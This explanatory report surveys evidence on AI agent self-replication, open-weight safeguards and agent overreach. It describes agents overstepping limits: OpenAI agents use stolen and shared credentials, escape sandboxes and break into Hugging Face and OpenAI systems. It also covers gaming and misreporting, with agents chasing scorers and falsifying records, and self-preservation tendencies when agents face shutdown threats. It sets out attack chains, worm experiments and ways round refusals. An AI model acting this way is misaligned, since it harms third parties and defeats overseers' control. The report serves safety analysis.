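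The copies were also smaller than Palisade's. Only 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, and copies on the others were designed to send their requests to a model elsewhere on the network. In the main runs, even those five did not run their own model, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and shared them among all the copies. In separate tests on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up a working model server and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers believe that sharing the GPUs did not increase how far the worm spread, but acknowledge that it may have sped up the spread. A worm that started with one GPU might have had many copies waiting for the same model.

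Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Using public information about them, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Old training data therefore does little to limit an open-weight agent if its harness can supply newer information. A company that hasn't updated its software this month could still be at risk from a model published last year.

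### Cheap devices instead of data centres

All of these tests used data-centre hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examined whether an agent could do without it. The two Anthropic researchers ran several experiments, though the one with the most striking equipment did not involve self-replication.

Researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, across them because no single box had enough memory for it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers divided up and installed the model themselves. The experiment shows that this hardware can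 run a model of this size if somebody sets it up.

*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that criminals have already infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes, with a program called Kimwolf. But the research estimates that a network that size has only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which rent for around $110 to $140 an hour in total at October's prices. An agent would gain very little speed by moving to TV boxes, but no cloud provider could switch them all off.

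Zhou and Freeman separately tested installation on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of device. They also let agents leave notes for later ones, and the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. 华尔街见闻 reports that letting the small model ask a much stronger one for advice did not help, because the small model could not come up with the right questions when it was stuck.

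The replication experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

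The researchers had left remote access to the devices open without a password, so the agents did not have to break in. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 directed the work, but the model the worm installed on each device was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. If so, the devices did not receive the model that had proved capable of spreading, and the worm would have depended on GLM-5.2 continuing to run elsewhere.

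Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. As of early December, that deadline was still a few weeks away. Palisade's results make the forecast believable, since the 35-billion-parameter Qwen models went from no copies to a 13% success rate within one generation on a harder test. A model that matched GLM-5.2 with passwords switched off would still be some way from spreading through real homes. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

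Very small models are further from being able to replicate themselves. Saxton tried a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial of a model far smaller than the ones Anthropic tested, but it is a reminder that a model that fits on a device may not be able to do a long job there.

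### How much harder are real systems?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, publicly criticized the Anthropic study. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, the prompt told them to spread, and the targets required no login. Kurtzer thought the experiment still didn't support the study's headline.

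Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model breaking into TV boxes and installing itself on them. Zhou and Freeman had already said much the same. According to 华尔街见闻, they left the targets open because they thought other benchmarks had already measured the ability to find and attack targets, and they wanted to know whether agents could install a model afterwards. Testing the steps separately is reasonable, but it leaves the same gap as *RepliBench*, because nobody has seen a small model combine them.

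The objection that the agents were following instructions matters less when assessing capability, but some researchers have also tested agents that nobody told to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers), and over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. Pan and colleagues also saw an agent copy itself during an unrelated task after it learned that people planned to shut it down. Both teams had set up situations in which copying would be useful, so these results don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary work.

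The strongest objection is that production systems are much better protected than the test machines. Air and colleagues accept this about their own targets. Real applications often sit behind firewalls and software that detects intruders or limits repeated requests, and they rarely store login details where Palisade put them. Even after breaking into an application, an attacker would typically need further steps to control the machine. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that their network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, that every machine could contact every other, and that every machine had a weakness. They did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones.

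Air and colleagues reply that models are getting better at breaking in anyway, and that their contribution is to show what happens after a break-in. Guan and colleagues argue that the limits apply to their prototype, not to the threat. They also point out that most real attacks exploit known flaws and careless settings, as their worm did, rather than newly discovered flaws.

Other research is mixed. Guan and colleagues describe a system called ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network, so agents can do well outside artificial targets. However, ARTEMIS used large closed models and did not replicate. Guan and colleagues also cite an assessment of 17 models in which none completed an attack from start to finish against state-of-the-art defences. An agent could plausibly find a weakness in a real company, but a worm needs to keep finding them.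 As 华尔街见闻 explains, Zhou and Freeman borrow from epidemiology the idea that a worm dies out if each copy produces fewer than one further copy on average. Defenders could therefore stop it without securing every machine, but the tests can't show how many they would need to secure because the researchers chose how many machines were weak.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to an agent that already has administrator rights over a cloud account, because it doesn't need to break into that account. For such an agent, the best evidence is the Fudan results and Palisade's results after the break-in, and both suggest that current open-weight models can often make a working copy of themselves. The critics' argument applies mainly when the agent then tries to spread to machines that belong to someone else.

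Even inside the account, no one in the tests tried to stop the agent. The table compares the four tests in which agents went through the whole process of setting up copies.

| Test | Planted weaknesses or other way in | Named targets | Suitable hardware | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, March 2025 | The researchers supplied a login key, so there was no break-in | Yes, a login service provided the target | Yes, a container with its own data-centre GPU | None, though a time limit represented the time before a person noticed |
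| Palisade, May 2026 | One simple weakness on each target, leading to full control | Yes, in the prompt | Yes, on every target | None |
| Toronto, June 2026 | At least one weakness on every machine | No, but all 33 machines were within reach | Five machines counted as having GPUs, while a shared pool ran the model in the main test | None, and no antivirus software |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Remote access open without a password | No, but the network had only eight machines | Yes, cloud computers imitating Android devices | None reported |

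## How much does it matter that the weights are public?

If an operator gives an open-weight agent and a closed one the same administrator credential, the cloud provider will treat their requests identically, because it checks only identity and permission. But a closed model normally runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can screen what the agent sends and cut it off. When an operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can't see what the agent does or stop it.

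### What a developer gives up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists what the developer of a closed model can do after release: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, because anyone can keep a copy, pass it on and run it in private.

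For an agent in a cloud account, losing the developer's ability to cut off access to the model would matter most in an emergency. If an agent that relied on Claude began creating machines its operator didn't want, Anthropic could suspend the customer's access, and every instance using that access would stop working. Moonshot AI could do nothing comparable about a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a customer's own GPUs. It is less clear how often a developer would notice in time, because starting a server is ordinary work and a request with a valid credential looks much the same whether or not the operator wanted it.

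Some of the protections on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking skills, don't come with a download. According to Baptista and Chen, who covered its August launch for Reuters, Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The training is in the weights, but the screening and monitoring are separate software, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

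The operator becomes responsible for everything else, which eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists as access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement. The operator still decides what the credential allows, which network traffic can leave and how much the account can spend, none of which depended on the model's developer. The operator also gains some control, since it can record every request to its own model server and switch that server off.

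### Do refusals help?

The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In Palisade's replication tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs against the first machine (62%), Qwen3.6-27B refused 11 of 59 (19%), and Qwen3.6-35B refused none of 31. The closed models also differed, with GPT-5.4 refusing 56% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 refusing 10%, so openness doesn't explain the differences.

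Refusal rates also varied widely for a single model. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of its 114 runs against the second machine but 327 of 421 (78%) against the third, with the same weights. Air and colleagues describe the refusals as inconsistent and found that describing the task differently could avoid them. Counting refusals as failures cuts Qwen3.5-122B's success rate on the first machine from 19% to 7%, but Qwen3.6-27B's falls only from 33% to 27%.

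Most of this probably wouldn't carry over to an agent with administrator rights. The Qwen models often refused because they classified the task as "unauthorized access", and an agent that starts a server with a valid credential isn't breaking into anything. A model that refuses to hack a stranger's machine may still set up a second copy of itself in its operator's account.

Tests of newer open models are not encouraging either. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model's safeguards "mixed" but found that they allowed it to help develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

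Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though the gap is so large that bias in the choice of tests seems unlikely to explain all of it. But they tested Claude with its safeguards in place, and many of the safeguards in closed models are outside the weights. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, it had the closed models' system-level safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, much of Claude's advantage over GLM-5.3 in these tests would probably disappear.

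### Can training make safeguards last?

Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, and AISI says this often reverses refusal training easily. Researchers have proposed many ways to make safeguards survive retraining, but so far there is little reason to rely on them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success, which makes claims of resistance hard to compare.

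Further training can also compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it to, according to earlier research cited in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. A company that adapts an open model to its own paperwork could therefore end up with an agent that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, and would have to test it to find out.

A developer can instead try to leave dangerous skills out of the weights. Moonshot AI found that K3.1 Pro had become better at hacking as a side effect of training on code, so it removed security-related data before training the version it published. A version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts on an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, and the published version solved 81.0%. Few companies publish a comparison like this, and it is useful partly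 because it shows how small an effect removing the data had.

Data removal looks even less promising against replication inside an account, because replicating there takes everyday skills that a developer could hardly remove and still have a working agent.

### How many months do defenders have?

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Estimates of the lag vary widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. AISI ran its own hacking tests in July and again for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

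| Estimate | Ability | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | Four months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Four to seven months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About five months, from the closed model's release to the open weights |

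Part of the difference comes from the date of measurement. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. Barry's figure is from mid-October, before K3.1 Pro was publicly available. At the time, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

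The lag also depends on the subject, and a model that is close to the frontier in general can evidently be far behind it in hacking. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British institutes gave Kimi K3 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

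Longer tests tend to show a larger gap. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so those scores may make open models look closer than they are.

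The general lag between closed and open-weight models is the better guide for an operator worried about copies inside its own account, because making those copies is mostly system administration. The operator has perhaps three or four months after a closed model becomes good at that work before an open-weight model does too. Owners of machines that an agent would have to break into may have five to seven months. Models that run on one cheap GPU take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

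Some defenders get more time than these figures suggest, because they receive a closed model before the public does. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users remain exposed until the fixes reach them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so even people who installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed for a while.

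### What defenders get from open models

A careful organisation might have good reasons to want an open model. AISI mentions that people can run one without sending data to its developer, adapt it to particular tasks and study it in ways that require the weights. The developer also can't change or retire it while somebody's systems depend on it.

Hugging Face needed such a model in July 2026, after an autonomous agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first sent them to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This analysis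 sent none of the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, outside the company.

Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in their reputation, but its account is specific and doesn't use the episode to argue against safeguards on closed models. It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one, which is easier for a company with its own GPUs and engineers than for a small business. When Hugging Face wrote the disclosure, it didn't know which model had driven the attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the agents were OpenAI's own, so the defenders used an open model against agents from a closed developer.

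Open models are also often cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on that test. Low prices help both volunteers who want to check old code for flaws and people who want to run a thousand agents against other people's servers.

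So far, the harm has been smaller than some people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence of much change. Then came a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive period of repairs.

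Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. But an open-source agent may call a closed model, so the attack may not have depended on open weights. A few months of experience with GLM-5.3 can't settle Lambert's question either, because the attacks that would prove Lambert wrong may take longer to organise.

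### What changes for a careful operator?

A closed agent can install an open model as its copy, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests, so an operator can't avoid the consequences of public weights just by choosing a closed model. Anthropic could cut off the original agent, but the copy would keep running. The copy would be a different and weaker model, which may make it less able to spread further. It might also follow its instructions differently, so what the operator had learned about the original agent's behaviour would be a poor guide to the copy's.

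Inside the account, a careful operator would set the same limits on identities, network traffic and spending for either kind of agent, and store the logs where the agent can't alter them. These limits don't depend on how well the model behaves or on who holds its weights. The operator of a self-hosted model also has to monitor the agent's requests and actions, because no developer will catch what the operator misses.

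Public weights matter much more once a copy is running on somebody else's hardware. The developer of a closed model can still cut off a copy that depends on the developer's service, but stopping an open-weight copy with its own GPU requires finding the machine and getting whoever controls it to turn it off.

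## Do agents take or use access that nobody meant them to have?

Most replication tests tell the agent to spread, so they can't show how often it would exceed its instructions. This tendency is harder to measure than capability because it depends on the task's wording, the tools within reach and what the agent expects to score well. Researchers can also cause the behaviour by accident if they set a task with no permitted solution.

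### Extra copies in an overloaded cluster

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure agents' propensity by giving them ordinary maintenance work. They tested 21 open-weight and closed models in a Kubernetes cluster. Each agent could send commands to the cluster and read its files, manuals and old logs. Every model had ten trials in each of two situations.

In the first, the prompt told the agent that it was a service handling outside requests and had to keep its own load at a healthy level. If the load rose too high, it "must take appropriate measures". The prompt never mentioned copies, but starting more instances is the normal remedy for an overloaded service, and the agent had a tool for it. Every model in the paper's main results started at least one new instance in 70% or more of its trials, which is mostly evidence that the models interpreted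 the task correctly.

The paper's main finding, that over half the models showed a strong tendency towards "uncontrolled" replication, depends on a narrower measure. The overuse rate is the share of trials in which an agent created more instances than it needed to fix the problem. The risk score multiplies the rate of successful replication by the average of the overuse rate and a rescaled count of all the instances the model created, so a model scores high only if it both copies itself and creates more instances than it needs.

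Models that were equally able to add instances differed widely on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed the overload in all ten trials, creating 20 instances in total and never too many. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, also fixed it every time, but created 66 instances and exceeded the requirement in every trial. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which restates the experiment, concludes that a model's capability alone doesn't determine the risk. Starting three times as many servers as necessary is wasteful, but it isn't an escape.

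This was also expansion rather than replication, because the new instances ran in a cluster the agent already managed. The closed models ran outside the cluster, so their "replicas" contained no weights, though the paper defines self-replication as copying the weights along with the software.

In a variation on the first situation that is more worrying for an operator, the researchers told the agent that it was not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then started new instances in two trials instead of nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in none instead of ten. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, still did so in nine. The researchers write that the Claude models stopped completely, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 adding instances in all ten trials. They had deliberately made the instructions conflict, so an agent might have had no way to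 reduce the load without breaking the rule, but it could still have left the task unfinished, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Zhang and colleagues then added a threat that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. With the threat, o4-mini started new instances in three trials, up from two, fixed the overload in three, up from none, and created too many instances in two, up from none. They describe this result as a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake", but it rests on ten trials of one model. The other three models in this comparison started new instances, and started too many, as often as before.

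In the second situation, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service. The researchers told the agent in its prompt that the cluster was short of resources, but also that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available. They counted the task as complete if the agent set up a separate deployment that the process wasn't shutting down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 created too many instances in nine trials, though it had never done so in the first situation, while Qwen2.5-72B went from overuse in every trial to none. These results suggest that a model's good behaviour in one job does not reliably predict its behaviour in the next. Because the prompt made availability the agent's main goal, they are weak evidence of a wish to survive, but they show that some agents will work around the owner's attempt to take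 resources back.

AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Both results make sense if agents mostly copy themselves when copies help with the job. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, extra instances were the obvious way to do the job, whereas most tests give an agent no reason to make a second copy. AISI's result is therefore reassuring about agents that might replicate for no apparent reason, but less so about an agent whose operator has told it to keep a website up no matter what.

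### Overreach without copying

Agents exceed their authority in many ways besides copying themselves. By August 2026, AISI had seen some agents do so in its own tests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had misconfigured some of the prompts. No agent broke out of its sandbox. But in some runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks don't explain every case.

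METR collected earlier cases for the risk assessment it published in May 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the publicly reported incidents happened during real use.

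METR graded each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to hide this. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved some deception as well as overreach, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. It also judged that some incidents came close in severity to what starting a small rogue deployment would require.

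The catalogue can't show how often this happens. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it considered cheating, but catalogued only those it found most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published documents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. All the public cases came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none involved the Chinese open-weight models that an operator is now most likely to download. METR also can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

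### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case of agents using credentials that nobody meant them to have began at OpenAI in May 2026. The company published a technical report on it in August. Its agents worked in isolated containers, many without internet access, but could install software from an internal package server using a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May another agent was missing a file from a protein database, so it left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared credential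 already allowed the agents to write there, so they didn't need to break into anything.

By 26 May some agents had found a flaw in the server that gave them access to the internet. In unrelated research the same day, agents found six Hugging Face user credentials that people had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The team decided not to stop the work or tell anyone more senior, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the company's report.

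A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in that test used another flaw in the package server to obtain its administrator credentials. They created a new administrator account thirteen minutes later and a second one nine minutes after that. At this point the agents had administrator access to one service, not to a cloud account, but here too the new accounts could keep working after the credential used to create them stopped working.

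On 27 June a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

It continued until the agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server started on 6 July without the old messages, and OpenAI stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

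Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and by the evening they had a new message board. OpenAI notes that the research model behind much of this activity had trained while the first board and the improvised internet access existed. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task, and that the probing became more common during one of the training runs. Rebuilding the server had deleted the messages, but it did not remove any habits the model had learned.

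### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. Roughly 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 helped attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

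On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the package server. The agents also took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal and used it to run programs and contact other sites. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the board for the other agents. Early the next day, one agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's processing system reveal secrets, including credentials for its production systems. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on the machines that processed datasets.

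From there they advanced largely by using credentials they found. They got temporary credentials for the machines' cloud roles from the compromised workers. They also found a key to the tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters, and later credentials for its private network. They went from running code in one container to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, without help from a person.

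OpenAI reports that by the end, agents had run code on 41 production workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, though OpenAI's detailed account describes that access as read-only, and had created a highly privileged container in another. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. One agent changed a private repository and submitted the change for review, which set off an automated workflow, but nobody merged the change into Hugging Face's software.

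The damage could have spread much further, because many people download open-weight models from Hugging Face. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean.

The attack had weakened before Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was.

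Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

OpenAI found the connection because agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to create a new administrator credential for the package server. They then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, obtained credentials for its identity system, and used these to create load balancers, which route internet traffic to a company's servers. This may have exposed some internal systems. In all, the agents read 956 stored secrets,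 including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An alert that day led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. This was nine days after agents first ran commands on its machines and more than three weeks after the 27 June alert. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI has since stopped using the research model and tightened its isolation and monitoring.

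### What were the agents after?

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tests online. METR thinks most were more interested in how the tests were scored. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. An AI model assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

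Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents still worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

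The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Such objections rarely had much effect. METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did.

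The agents tried to falsify records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain altered results. The alterations METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But METR's catalogue contained nothing like this two months earlier, so its conclusion that routine monitoring would catch every incident may already be out of date.

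METR's investigation has important weaknesses. The researchers used AI agents to read most of the material. These agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught the agents making errors and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published text, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the outside analysis to the events of early July. The evidence about the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

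### How far does this apply to open-weight agents?

The models were closed, and about 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The company had switched off safeguards that customers' agents would normally have. The task was to break into software, so an agent that attacked a website was using the skills under test on the wrong target. OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, so the size of the group is not evidence of replication.

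Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent copying its own weights. METR's team did not examine the full extent of the intrusion, so its findings alone can't rule this out. OpenAI gives a broader account of what the agents took, but mentions model weights only when explaining how staff secured them afterwards. The agents had broken into one of the main sites for downloading open models and controlled machines there. As far as these accounts show, they used that access to look for test data and scoring information, and didn't try to set up a model of their own.

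Their actions come closer to expansion. They started new containers, installed a program that let them control Hugging Face's workers remotely, and created resources in OpenAI's cloud.

The reduced safeguards probably mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests suggest, but clear instructions to stay within bounds could plausibly have a large effect. A downloaded model comes without that harness. Its operator can write similar instructions, but would have to test whether the model follows them.

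The hacking test doesn't explain all the incidents, though. The first incidents in May came from tasks involving a spreadsheet and a missing scientific file, which are much like the tasks companies give agents every day. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight on a task that turns out to be impossible recreates some of those conditions.

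Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing, Axios reports. But nearly all of this evidence comes from closed models. Zhang and colleagues tested open-weight models, but these were much weaker than those available now, and the experiment measured how many instances the models started rather than whether they would use a stranger's credentials. There is little public evidence about how often an agent built on Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 would use access that nobody meant it to have.

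### A drive to persist, or a task taken too far?

The agents in these incidents may have begun to develop a drive to keep themselves running. Or they may simply take whatever access seems useful for finishing a task, including access they know is off limits.

The July incident fits the second reading much better. Many agents risked their own runs so that others could learn something. One coordinator approved an experiment only if the agent carrying it out would accept "permadeath", and that agent decided to go ahead. Another agent, with much of its budget left, gave up its chance to continue because it already looked unlikely to score well. An agent with a strong drive to survive would have been unlikely to make these sacrifices. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, a few of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and decided to wait. Fortune (2026) reports that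 Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious.

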